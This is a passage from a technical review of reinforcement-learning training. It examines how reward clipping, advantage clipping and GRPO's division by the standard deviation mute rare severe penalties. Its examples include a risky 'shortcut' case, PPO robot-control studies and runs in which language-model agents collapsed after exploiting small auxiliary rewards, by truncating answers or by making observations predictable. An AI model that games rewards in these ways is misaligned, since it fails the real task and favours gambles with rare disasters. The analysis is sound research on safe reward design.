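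Schaul and colleagues capped Pop-Art's scale at 1000, which may have made the collapses worse. With a statistics step size of 0.001, Pop-Art normally keeps normalized targets within about ±32. With the cap, a target of -1,000,000 becomes about -1000, far outside that range. The collapses are therefore weaker evidence against Pop-Art in general than they would be if the scale had not been capped.

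The stable scores also don't show that the other agent learned to avoid the reset. It had ten value outputs, five of them trained on clipped rewards, and it used whichever had recently earned the most points. It could keep playing well by relying on outputs for which losing a million points counted as losing one. An agent that can read the score on the screen can also predict the reset, whereas in the shortcut example nothing distinguishes the attempt that fails from the 999 that succeed.

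## Measurements of extreme advantages in simulated robot control

The Atari experiments changed the rewards and compared final scores. Researchers studying simulated robot control have also measured the advantages and gradients during training. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), Garg, Zhanson and colleagues did this for PPO on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where agents learn, for example, to make a jointed figure run or hop. They concluded that PPO's clipping rules help mainly by suppressing extreme gradients.

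### How the tails grew during training

Garg and colleagues removed ratio clipping, gradient-norm clipping and value clipping from PPO to study the unclipped gradients. The resulting version, PPO-NoClip, still normalized advantages. Value clipping computes the critic's squared error twice, once with the new prediction and once with that prediction held within 0.2 of the old one, and trains on the larger error. Once a penalty has pulled the prediction down by 0.2, that sample contributes no further gradient, however large the penalty is.

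They measured the tails by kurtosis, which for $N$ values $x_i$ with mean $\bar x$ is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac1N\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\big(\frac1N\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\big)^2}.$$

They report kurtosis as its fourth root, which is about 1.31 for a normal distribution, and average that root over the eight tasks and 30 random seeds. Each measurement used the 64 samples of one minibatch.

With so few samples, this measure is a poor indicator of rare events. The kurtosis of 64 values cannot exceed about 62, so its fourth root cannot exceed 2.81. In the shortcut example, a minibatch with one penalty reaches that limit, and a minibatch without one gives about 1. Only 3% of minibatches contain a penalty, so the average is about 1.1. This is lower than for a normal distribution, even though the value for the full distribution is about 6.7. A high average in these experiments therefore means that many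 minibatches contained values that were extreme compared with the other samples, so such values were not as rare as one in a thousand.

On the first gradient step after each rollout, a sample's policy gradient is its score times its advantage. Garg and colleagues measured the two factors separately. The scores stayed light-tailed, but the advantages became more heavy-tailed during training, mainly because of negative advantages. The policy and critic gradients also became more heavy-tailed. A2C, an older policy-gradient method, showed the same trend more weakly.

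Later steps on the same rollout added another source of extreme gradients. As the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, the probability ratios became heavy-tailed too. Garg and colleagues explain this with a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution. If the new standard deviation $\sigma_1$ is larger than the old one $\sigma_2$, the ratio has a tail index of

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2},$$

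and only its moments below $\alpha^*$ are finite. By this formula, a 16% increase in the standard deviation is enough to make the kurtosis of the ratio infinite.

When the number of passes over each rollout was raised from 10 to 20 or 30, the ratios became more heavy-tailed and the agents received less reward, while the tails of the advantages stayed the same. The usual clipping rules counteracted the extreme ratios but not the extreme advantages.

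### Clipping the negative advantages

Garg and colleagues then tested whether the extreme advantages do any harm. They put a lower limit on negative advantages, tuned separately for each task. Average reward improved substantially on five of the eight tasks and did not change on the other three.

For each task, they chose the limit that gave the best reward, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. They say that tuning a limit for every task may be impractical, and that they only wanted to show that the tails can hurt learning. The result is fairly convincing for these eight tasks, since clipping didn't worsen performance on any of them, but it depends on what the clipped advantages represented.

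### A median in place of the clipping rules

If PPO's clipping rules mainly suppress outliers, an estimator designed for outliers should be able to replace them. Garg and colleagues used the geometric median-of-means. It splits a minibatch into $b$ blocks, computes the average gradient $\hat\mu_i$ of each block, and takes the point with the smallest total distance to these averages:

$$\hat\mu = \arg\min_{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\lVert \hat\mu_i-\mu\rVert_2.$$

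An ordinary average minimizes the sum of squared distances, so each block pulls on it in proportion to its distance. Here every block pulls equally hard at any distance, much as all large errors count the same under error clipping.

With 8 blocks of 8 samples, this estimator did clearly better than PPO-NoClip on seven tasks and came close to standard PPO. Hopper was the exception. The estimator did not beat standard PPO on any task, but it needed none of the three clipping rules, which supports the view that those rules work largely by limiting outliers.

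In the shortcut example, the estimator would remove the penalty almost completely. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut half the time and the advantages are unnormalized. A block of 8 samples then has about a 0.4% chance of containing a penalty. The median stays among the blocks without a penalty unless at least four of the eight blocks contain one, which happens in about one minibatch in 56 million. A run of a million steps with ten passes over the data has only about 156,000 minibatches. The average update is therefore about +0.25 instead of -0.25, and a larger penalty would not change it. For half of the blocks to contain a penalty, each would need about 1400 samples, or 11,000 per minibatch.

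This may seem to contradict the theorem that Garg and colleagues cite in favour of the estimator. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its distance from the true mean is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of one sample's gradient. For an ordinary average, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $1/\delta$, which is much larger when $\delta$ is small. But the variance in the shortcut example is 500, so with 64 samples and $\ln(1/\delta) = 2$, the expression comes to about 4. The true gradient is only -0.25, so an estimate of +0.25 is well within the bound.

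*Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) restates the more general result behind this theorem. The result requires each block's average to be near the true mean with probability above one half. In the shortcut example, the average of a block without the event is typically off by 0.5, twice the size of the gradient, so the result can only give an error bound larger than 0.5.

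### Critic error or real losses

Garg and colleagues treat the extreme negative advantages as outliers that disturb learning. They observed that the negative advantages changed a great deal, while the returns became only slightly more heavy-tailed and the critic's predictions did not change noticeably. They infer from this that the critic overestimates the value of actions with negative advantages, which would mean that clipping removes errors.

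Other work confirms that critics on these tasks are inaccurate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) compared the critic that agents use in training with one fitted to five million samples from the current policy. The fitted critic gave much less noisy gradients, although the ordinary critic was still better than none. Marchesini and Amato's *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) improved the critic by searching among slightly altered copies of its network, and the agents then earned higher returns on common robot-control tasks.

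Still, the pattern that Garg and colleagues found does not prove that the critic is wrong. The critic predicts the average return over all actions in a state, so even a perfect critic overestimates the return from an action that turns out badly. In the shortcut example with an accurate critic, all the extreme advantages are negative, and none of them come from critic error.

A fall in Hopper can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The documentation of Gymnasium, a library of test environments, lists a default reward of 1 per step for staying healthy, plus a reward for moving forward and a small deduction for effort. A fall ends the episode without a separate penalty, so the agent loses only its future rewards. If a good agent receives about 2.5 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, its discounted future rewards total about 250. An agent early in training that would soon have fallen anyway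 loses far less. Negative advantages can therefore become more extreme during training because a better agent loses more when it falls. Returns would stay between 0 and about 250, so their distribution would not be heavy-tailed. Falls can't fully explain the growth of the negative tail, because it also grew in HalfCheetah, where a fall does not end the episode.

An extreme advantage can also come from a real loss that the algorithm attributes to the wrong action. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the true value of intermediate states by running many continuations from each one. The true values often changed sharply from one state to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. This happened in language models and in FrozenLake, a small game where an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The predictions became flatter and less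 accurate as the grid grew.

Part of the reason lies in the critic's targets. When the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, every state in an episode has the same target $R$. For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the squared error is then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T (v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalizes any variation within the episode, including correct variation. Li and colleagues reduced the problem in language models by training the critic on only three well-separated states per answer. The critic's squared error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through an answer, by 11% at 60%, and by 21% at 90%.

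If a critic fails to detect a sharp drop in value when it happens, a large negative temporal-difference error appears some steps later. With $\lambda$ below 1, the actions just before that error get most of the negative advantage, even if an earlier action caused the drop. Clipping these advantages reduces the penalty on the wrong actions, but it also weakens the small signal that reaches the action responsible.

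Repeated continuations could show whether the critic was too optimistic, in which case other actions from the same state would also lead to low returns, or whether the advantage is informative, in which case only the sampled action would. For the shortcut, though, a few dozen continuations would almost always succeed and make the failed attempt look like noise, and it would take thousands to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand disaster from noise.

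Some work on heavy-tailed rewards assumes that the extremes are noise. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) uses medians of means and truncated averages, and reports that adaptive clipping stabilized DQN when the reward noise was heavy-tailed. In language-model training, *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) clips the product of the probability ratio and the advantage to a symmetric range, partly because prompts that the model answers correctly at least 70% of the time produce a heavy negative tail. Wrong answers are the rare failures on these prompts, so the clip weakens the signal from them.

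If the critic causes the extremes, an engineer can limit the critic instead of the advantages. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* uses a scaled arctangent to restrict the critic's predictions to the range of possible returns. In its tests with a modified PPO objective, this restriction stabilized training at $\lambda = 0.99$, which was otherwise unstable. In the shortcut example, the range would be -2000 to 1. Restricting the critic rules out predictions of impossible returns but leaves a real penalty at full size, so it is better than clipping advantages wherever an engineer knows the worst possible outcome.

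Overall, the evidence favours Garg and colleagues for the tasks they tested. Extreme advantages were frequent, critics on such tasks are known to be poor, and clipping the extremes raised the true reward. None of this evidence applies to a task with a rare disaster, where clipping would lower the measured reward only if the evaluation were long enough to include the disaster.

### How much PPO owes to details of its code

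Clipping is only one of the things that distinguish PPO's code from its published algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine such details:

- value clipping
- reward scaling
- a special initialization of the networks
- a learning rate that falls during training
- reward clipping
- normalized observations
- clipped observations
- tanh activations
- gradient-norm clipping

They compared PPO with PPO-M, which keeps ratio clipping but drops these details, and with TRPO+, which adds the details to PPO's predecessor TRPO. They also tuned a version of PPO without ratio clipping. The table gives the average rewards on three MuJoCo tasks. Each average covers at least 80 agents.

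| Task | TRPO | PPO-M | TRPO+ | PPO | PPO without ratio clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2791 | 2735 | 3050 | 3292 | 2867 |
| Hopper | 2043 | 2142 | 2466 | 2513 | 2371 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1030 | 806 | 831 |

The implementation details explain most of PPO's gain over TRPO, whether they are added to PPO-M or to TRPO. On Hopper, PPO beats TRPO by 470 points, and adding the details to PPO-M accounts for 371 of these, or 79%. The share is 60% on Humanoid and 111% on Walker2d, where PPO-M did slightly worse than TRPO. Adding the details to TRPO instead accounts for 52% of the gain on Walker2d, 90% on Hopper and about twice the whole gain on Humanoid.

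It is less clear which details matter. In the ablation of four details on Walker2d and Humanoid, reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect. The ablation did not include reward clipping. In the search for the best settings without ratio clipping, the best reward clipping limits were 30 on Walker2d, 10 on Humanoid and 2.5 on Hopper, so these results don't suggest a single limit that works well in general. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* found that gradient clipping gave a small improvement and that the exact limit made little difference.

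Reward scaling also affects how much clipping reduces rare penalties, because the code scales rewards before clipping them. In the shortcut example, if the discounted sum that sets the scale restarts at every episode, its standard deviation settles at about 45. Scaling turns the penalty into -45, which the usual limit of 10 reduces to -10, and turns the gain of 1 into 0.022. The clipped penalty equals only 447 ordinary gains, fewer than the 999 needed to refuse the shortcut.

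If the agent faces the same choice many times within one long episode, the discounted sum varies about seven times as much. The penalty then becomes about -6.3, which is within the clipping limit, so the shortcut keeps its negative value. Whether the same clipping range cuts off a large penalty can therefore depend on the length of an episode.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that ratio clipping matters little once the details are tuned. That holds on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the version without ratio clipping scored 13% lower, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. In both this study and the work of Garg and colleagues, the best learning rate without ratio clipping was roughly four to eight times lower than for standard PPO. Smaller steps also limit the damage from an extreme gradient, which helps reconcile the two studies.

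### A velocity penalty with a cap

The clearest benefit from limiting a penalty on a robot task comes from *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, whose agents had to hold a robot at a target position. The reward was

$$r = r_0(q) - \beta\,\min(e_v,\,c),$$

where $r_0(q)$ depends only on position and is largest at the target, and $e_v$ is the sum of the squared joint speeds. The comparison used a cap of $c = 4$ or no cap at all.

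The table shows the results for Pendubot, a two-link pendulum, and the seven-joint Franka arm. The holding time is the average length of the longest successful hold. The lowest target is the most negative return the critic had to predict, averaged over five measurements late in training. Each row comes from a single run.

| Task and speed penalty | Holding time | Mean target | Size of lowest target | Critic's squared error |
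|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot, none | 6.87 s | 31.9 | 910 | 320 |
| Pendubot, $\beta = 1$, no cap | 0.018 s | -928 | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot, $\beta = 1$, cap of 4 | 5.72 s | -245 | 1150 | 1040 |
| Franka, none | 14.58 s | 94.5 | 69.1 | 0.495 |
| Franka, $\beta = 1$, no cap | 0.008 s | -819 | 1910 | 1090 |
| Franka, $\beta = 1$, cap of 4 | 9.46 s | -99.2 | 187 | 149 |

Without the cap, the controllers for Pendubot and the arm both failed almost completely. The cap reduced the critic's squared error by a factor of about 25,000 on Pendubot and seven on the arm, and both robots could again hold their position for several seconds. Separate experiments with five seeds confirmed the recovery over a range of penalty weights. The uncapped agents failed even though their code used ratio clipping, value clipping and a gradient limit of 1, which fits Garg and colleagues' finding that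 PPO's usual rules leave extreme advantages in place.

Critic error explains the failure better on Pendubot than on the arm. On Pendubot, the square root of the critic's error was more than five times the critic's mean target without the cap and 13% of it with the cap. On the arm, it was 4% of the mean target without the cap and 12% with it, so the critic's relative error was smaller in the run that failed. The uncapped penalty may have hurt the arm mainly by making speed matter more than reaching the target.

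The cap did not change the goal. A robot at rest in the target position still gets the highest possible reward, because the position term is largest there and the speed penalty is zero with or without the cap. The two versions of the reward are also identical close to the goal, because the cap only takes effect when $e_v$ exceeds 4. To count as successful, each Pendubot joint must move at less than 0.5 radians per second, which keeps $e_v$ below 0.5. For the arm, $e_v$ must be below about 0.06. The cap therefore affects only how fast the robot may move on the way to the target.

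The agents did not need the speed penalty. Without it, they reached a successful state in 97% of Pendubot trials and 87% of Franka trials, and the table shows that they held it longer than with the capped penalty. An agent that moves too fast overshoots the target and loses later position rewards, which already encourages braking. However, if high speed could break the arm and the penalty represented that damage, the same cap would penalize a destructive movement no more per step than a moderately fast one.

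## Language-model training with and without division by the standard deviation

The robot-control agents in the last section estimated advantages with a critic. GRPO, the critic-free method for language models introduced earlier, instead compares each answer with others to the same prompt, usually in groups of 4 to 16. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") subtracts the group's mean reward but drops the division by its standard deviation. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the two advantages are

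$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon}, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r.$$

Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. The formulas differ only in whether they divide by the standard deviation, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of its effect.

### One failure in a group of eight

Suppose seven answers get the same reward and the eighth gets $D$ less. With GRPO, the eighth answer's advantage is exactly at the square-root bound, $-\sqrt7 \approx -2.65$, whatever the size of $D$. The table compares this with Dr. GRPO and ignores $\varepsilon$.

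| Reward gap | Failure, GRPO | Each other answer, GRPO | Failure, Dr. GRPO | Each other answer, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | -2.65 | +0.38 | -0.0009 | +0.0001 |
| 1 | -2.65 | +0.38 | -0.875 | +0.125 |
| 1000 | -2.65 | +0.38 | -875 | +125 |

Dividing by the standard deviation has two separate faults. It inflates trivial differences, so a reward gap of 0.001 counts as much as a wrong answer, and it caps large penalties, so a disastrous error counts no more than an ordinary wrong answer. An experiment can reveal one fault without revealing the other. Inflated differences can disturb training on any task where rewards vary slightly, but the cap matters only if some errors are much worse than others.

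In the shortcut example with groups of eight, the expected update is +0.46 with the division and -0.22 without it. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, therefore produces an update with the correct sign at this stage.

### The case for dividing

If an automatic checker marks each answer as right or wrong, all failures get the same reward, so there is no rare large penalty to cap. Dividing by the standard deviation then only changes how much each prompt counts. In Bay and Yearick's formula given earlier, GRPO's update for one prompt is proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it. An evenly split group has $\sigma = 0.5$ and a group of eight with one failure has $\sigma = 0.33$, so the second group gets 66% of the first group's weight with the division and 44% without it.

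For pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation helps a model learn from rare successes on hard prompts as much as from rare failures. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that the division raised the share of the gradient from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a training run on 6000 simulated prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

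The simulation treated each prompt as a separate success probability that training could raise, but real prompts share a network, so improving on one can come at the expense of another. Whether the extra weight is desirable also depends on the goal, because training directly raises the average success rate only without the division.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also calls the division reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards, but drops it in its own training because its rewards are graded. Wang cites a defence of the division as a kind of adaptive gradient, but argues that the defence fails when a small auxiliary reward supplies most of the variation within a group.

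### Forecasts that became too confident

The best evidence on heavy penalties comes from forecasting. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to predict real events. The model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. On each forecast date, it searched an archive of news published up to then, read articles, ran calculations and gave a probability for every possible outcome. The training set contained 3965 question-date pairs from 1028 resolved questions on the prediction market Polymarket.

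The reward was a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. Ye and colleagues used two such rules. For reported probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and actual outcome $y$, they are

$$S_{\text{Brier}} = -\sum_{k=1}^K \big(p_k - \mathbf 1[k=y]\big)^2, \qquad S_{\log} = \ln p_y.$$

The Brier score is never below -2, while the log score has no lower limit in theory. If the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 10%, the log score is -2.3, and it falls to -4.6 at 1% and -6.9 at 0.1%. This steep penalty for confident errors should keep a forecaster from exaggerating.

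The training code treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, so the worst log score is -6.9. This floor is a form of reward clipping, and Ye and colleagues prove that it makes the scoring rule improper. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 0.0005. Reporting 0 scores the same as reporting 0.0005 if the outcome occurs and slightly better if it doesn't, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0.

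#### How the division shifts the target

All forecasts in a group answer the same question, so they share one outcome. If outcome $k$ occurs, the standard deviation of a large group approaches $\sigma_k$, the spread of the scores $S(p,k)$ over the forecasts that the model tends to make. GRPO divides by this number, which gives outcome $k$ a weight of $1/(\sigma_k + \varepsilon)$ in training. Let $q(k)$ be the correct probability given the evidence the model has found. Averaging over the outcomes then yields Ye and colleagues' proposition: the update pushes the forecasts towards

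$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\varepsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\varepsilon)}$$

instead of $q(k)$. The two agree only if every outcome has the same spread. Subtracting the mean without dividing causes no such shift and only multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$, or 15/16 for their groups of 16.

For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and the model forecasts 85% half the time and 95% the other half. If the event happens, the log scores are -0.16 and -0.05, with a spread of 0.056. If it doesn't, they are -1.90 and -3.00, with a spread of 0.55. The shifted target is

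$$\tilde q = \frac{0.9/0.056}{0.9/0.056 + 0.1/0.55} \approx 98.9\%.$$

The spread is ten times as large when the forecast is wrong, so dividing by the standard deviation reduces the weight of the cases in which overconfidence is penalized.

The target also moves as the model learns. If the forecasts vary only slightly around $p$ and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the two spreads are in the ratio $(1-p) : p$, and the odds of the target are

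$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When $q$ is above one half, these odds exceed those of the current forecast, so training never stops pushing the forecast towards certainty. The ratio is the same for every smooth proper scoring rule with two outcomes, including the Brier score. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore cancels the difference between a mild scoring rule and a harsh one near any given forecast.

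Exaggerating a forecast is a gamble, like taking the shortcut. If the true probability is 90%, raising a forecast from 90% to 95% gains 0.05 nine times out of ten and loses 0.69 one time in ten, so it lowers the expected log score by 0.02. But if a group contains just these two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation turns their advantages into +1 and -1, and the bolder forecast gets +1 90% of the time. Larger groups don't fix this, because all their members still share one outcome. Gupta analysed this situation for reused tool results.

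The proposition implies overconfidence only in some cases. With several outcomes, the shift can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes. Ye and colleagues prove that it sharpens the forecast when more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. Their proof assumes fixed evidence, but in real training the forecasts in one group are based on different searches.

#### The ablations

Ye and colleagues trained four versions of the model, using either the Brier or the log score as the reward, with or without division by the standard deviation. Within each pair, the starting model, data, group size, optimizer and search tools were the same. They tested the versions on 797 combinations of event and date, drawn from 230 later events, with four forecasts for each combination. The table shows the results at training step 39, with invalid forecasts counted as the worst possible score.

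| Measure | Brier reward, divided | Brier reward, not divided | Log reward, divided | Log reward, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid forecasts out of 3188 | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score (higher is better) | -2.005 | -1.515 | -2.127 | -1.542 |

Training with the division made the forecasts worse than those of the untrained model, which had a Brier loss of 0.731. Giving every outcome the same probability had a loss of 0.771. Under the log reward, the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual outcome was about 12% with the division and 21% without it.

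The pair trained on the log score is the cleaner comparison because invalid forecasts hardly affect the gap between its two versions. In the Brier pair, they account for about half of the gap, and removing them leaves losses of about 0.71 and 0.67. Ye and colleagues also compared each pair only on forecasts that were valid in both versions, and the models trained without the division still scored significantly better.

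Accuracy, the share of forecasts whose most likely outcome was correct, did not differ significantly in either pair ($p = 0.099$ and $p = 0.114$). This fits the theory, because raising the favourite's probability from 60% to 95% doesn't change which outcome is the favourite. Ye and colleagues also split the Brier loss into components and found that most of the increase came from reliability, which measures whether events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, changed less. The models trained with the division gave higher probabilities to their favourites and had lower entropy.

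Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The main AlphaBet model, trained on the Brier score without division by the standard deviation, improved on both measures. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and its Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

These results are relevant to both faults, since the division inflated the small differences between forecasts that were all roughly right and shrank the large losses from confident errors. But the evidence is limited because the confidence intervals cover the choice of test questions and not differences between training runs. Errors were also common, and even the best version picked the wrong outcome about half the time. A model that makes costly errors this often gets far more data about them than one that fails once in a thousand attempts.

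### Training collapse from trivial differences

Two 2026 studies found that inflated reward differences can destroy a model's performance. In both, the reward included a small extra term, which became the main difference between the answers' rewards when every answer in a group failed.

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with the reward

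$$r = \text{correct} - \lambda\,\min(\text{length}/512,\ 1),$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0, length is measured in characters and $\lambda$ was usually 0.3. In a group of wrong answers, the shortest one gets the highest reward. If the rewards in such a group run from -0.30 to -0.05, the division produces advantages of about ±1.4, while subtracting the mean alone gives about ±0.12. A group with both right and wrong answers has undivided advantages of about ±0.7, so without the division the informative groups dominate.

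Yu also tested filters that discard groups whose answers all have the same score. A filter that uses only correctness removes groups in which every answer is wrong, while one that uses the full reward usually keeps them because the answers differ in length and therefore in score. The table gives the share of test problems solved after 40 steps.

| Filter | 1.5B model on GSM8K, GRPO | 1.5B model on GSM8K, Dr. GRPO | 7B model on MATH, GRPO | 7B model on MATH, Dr. GRPO |
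|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Full reward | 4.0% | 74.7% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Correctness only | 75.4% | 73.8% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

The 1.5B model started at about 71.5% and the 7B model at about 52%. In the failed GRPO runs, the answers shrank to 1–18 tokens. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 didn't prevent the collapse. The GRPO results for the 1.5B model are averages of four runs, three of which used the same seed. Every other result comes from a single run, but the gaps are probably too large to be due to chance.

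Even with the division, the model kept its accuracy when Yu gave the small reward to the longest wrong answer instead of the shortest, and when wrong answers earned credit for correct formatting. These tests, with one run per condition, suggest that an inflated reward is most dangerous when the easiest way to earn it also prevents correct answers, as cutting an answer short does.

Wang's experiments, described earlier, show the same problem in agents that take many steps. Qwen3 models performed household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and earned a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and division by the standard deviation collapsed. These runs used models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and some were in a shopping environment. In ALFWorld, the agents settled into behaviour that made every observation predictable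 and completed almost no tasks.

The next table shows the 4B model's success rate near the end of training, averaged over the last six checks. Each row is one run, and all runs use the same seed.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Division, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Division and prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Division and random reward of the same variance | 23.4% |
| Division and prediction reward, groups of failures removed | 39.6% |
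| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% |
| Neither | 52.6% |

Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored normal performance. In the run with a random reward, success fell by half even though the agent had no way to earn more of that reward, so inflated noise can harm learning even when the agent can't exploit it. The drop was smaller than with the prediction reward, which caused a complete collapse.

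The two runs without a prediction reward had success rates of 49.5% and 52.6% during training, which are too close to separate from noise. In a final evaluation on 140 games, however, the agent trained without dividing by the standard deviation succeeded in 57.9% and the one trained with the division in 42.9%. The task reward was pass-or-fail, apart from a small penalty for invalid actions. This result comes from one seed, but it is evidence that the division is not always a good default for such rewards.

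Wang also removed the division from an agent that had already collapsed, and its success rate did not recover. The advantages returned to their normal size, but by then the agent had no successful attempts to learn from.

### Smaller effects on other tasks

Most training that divides by the standard deviation does not collapse. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard mathematics problems. They sampled eight answers to each of 128 prompts per batch and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

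Liu and colleagues tested removing division by the standard deviation from a method that normalized rewards over the whole batch. On easy problems, the model soon answered nearly everything correctly, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it destabilized training. Removing the division improved both stability and accuracy. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference. The bands around their learning curves show how much each smoothed curve fluctuates, not how much separate runs differ, so small gaps between the curves are hard to judge.

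Liu and colleagues got better results by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch than by dividing by the group's own standard deviation. Using the batch avoids dividing a group with nearly identical rewards by its own very small standard deviation. *TRiMS*, a paper on shortening a model's answers, also favours the batch standard deviation. Its largest advantage was 1.88 with batch division and 3.75 with group division, which is the maximum possible for groups of $G = 16$ when the code computes the standard deviation with $G-1$. Both versions learned similarly at first, but reward dropped sharply near step 280 with group division. Accuracy on the AMC benchmark fell below 5% during training with group division and stayed above 10% with batch division.

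Dividing by the batch's standard deviation corrects inflated differences, but it doesn't reliably solve the problem of the cap. If every prompt in a batch of 1024 answers offered the shortcut, the expected update would still favour it by about 0.26.

The division can cause similar trouble when there is a critic. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* trained a 1.5B model on 1460 problems that it could already solve, so that any failure to reach a near-perfect reward would point to a fault in the training method. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems, which were not in the training set. The benefit was modest on a larger set of about 40,300 problems. The paper attributes this to training not having converged yet, so the advantages had not become small enough for the division to do much harm.

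Graded rewards differ by trivial amounts more often than pass-or-fail marks do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* trained a 7B model with and without dividing by the standard deviation, using rewards between 0 and 1 from a language-model judge and automatic checks. The two versions were similar at first, but the one without the division then improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The paper presents this comparison as a diagnostic, with a different judge from its main experiments, and shows only one run of each version.

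The version without the division also multiplied every advantage by 6, which is the same as dividing by a fixed standard deviation of 1/6. Adam largely cancels a constant factor, so the multiplier probably doesn't explain the improvement. A fixed scale preserves the size of a rare penalty relative to ordinary differences across all batches, which dividing by the group or batch standard deviation does not.

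### The missing test of a rare, severe penalty

Apart from AlphaBet, these experiments concern only the inflation of trivial differences, and none of them included an outcome far worse than an ordinary failure. AlphaBet penalized worse errors more heavily, but those errors were common and its log score could not fall below -6.9. None of the studies gave a model a severe safety penalty for something it did once in a thousand answers. The prediction that GRPO would favour such a gamble therefore rests on the arithmetic of normalizing rewards within a group and on AlphaBet's evidence for a related mechanism.

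A direct test would need more data than some of these studies used. Each of Yu's runs sampled five answers to each of 32 prompts per step for 40 steps, or 6400 answers. A one-in-a-thousand failure would occur about six times in training and about once in the evaluation on 1319 problems. AlphaBet collected 2048 forecasts at a time, which would contain about two such failures, usually in different groups of 16.

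The test would also have to control for gradient-norm clipping, which can reverse the sign of the update by itself and so hide any benefit of switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO.

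## Experiments that vary the failure penalty or give it a separate signal

Research on robot control comes closer to the missing test than language-model training does, because researchers often explicitly penalize falls and collisions. Some experiments vary the size of the penalty, and others take failures out of the reward and give them a separate signal. But failures were frequent in most of these experiments, which limits what we can learn from them about one-in-a-thousand disasters.

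### The smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe

Suppose a designer wants an agent to avoid failure whenever it can, whatever else it could earn. Too small a penalty leaves risky shortcuts worthwhile, and a needlessly large one slows learning. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a size that is always sufficient. They consider tasks that end in a safe or an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Their "Minmax penalty" is

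$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. $D$ is the longest time that any policy needs, on average, to finish the task. $C$ measures control. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference in their chances of ending safely from any one state; $C$ is the smallest of these differences. The penalty has to grow as $C$ shrinks, because a change of policy then prevents fewer failures.

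In the shortcut example, the ordinary rewards are 0 and 1, $D$ is one step and $C$ is 0.001. The formula gives a penalty of 1000, just above the break-even point of 999. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any larger penalty makes the best policy safe. They also state that any smaller penalty makes it unsafe. That second claim is too strong, because the shortcut already has a negative expected return at a penalty of 999.5.

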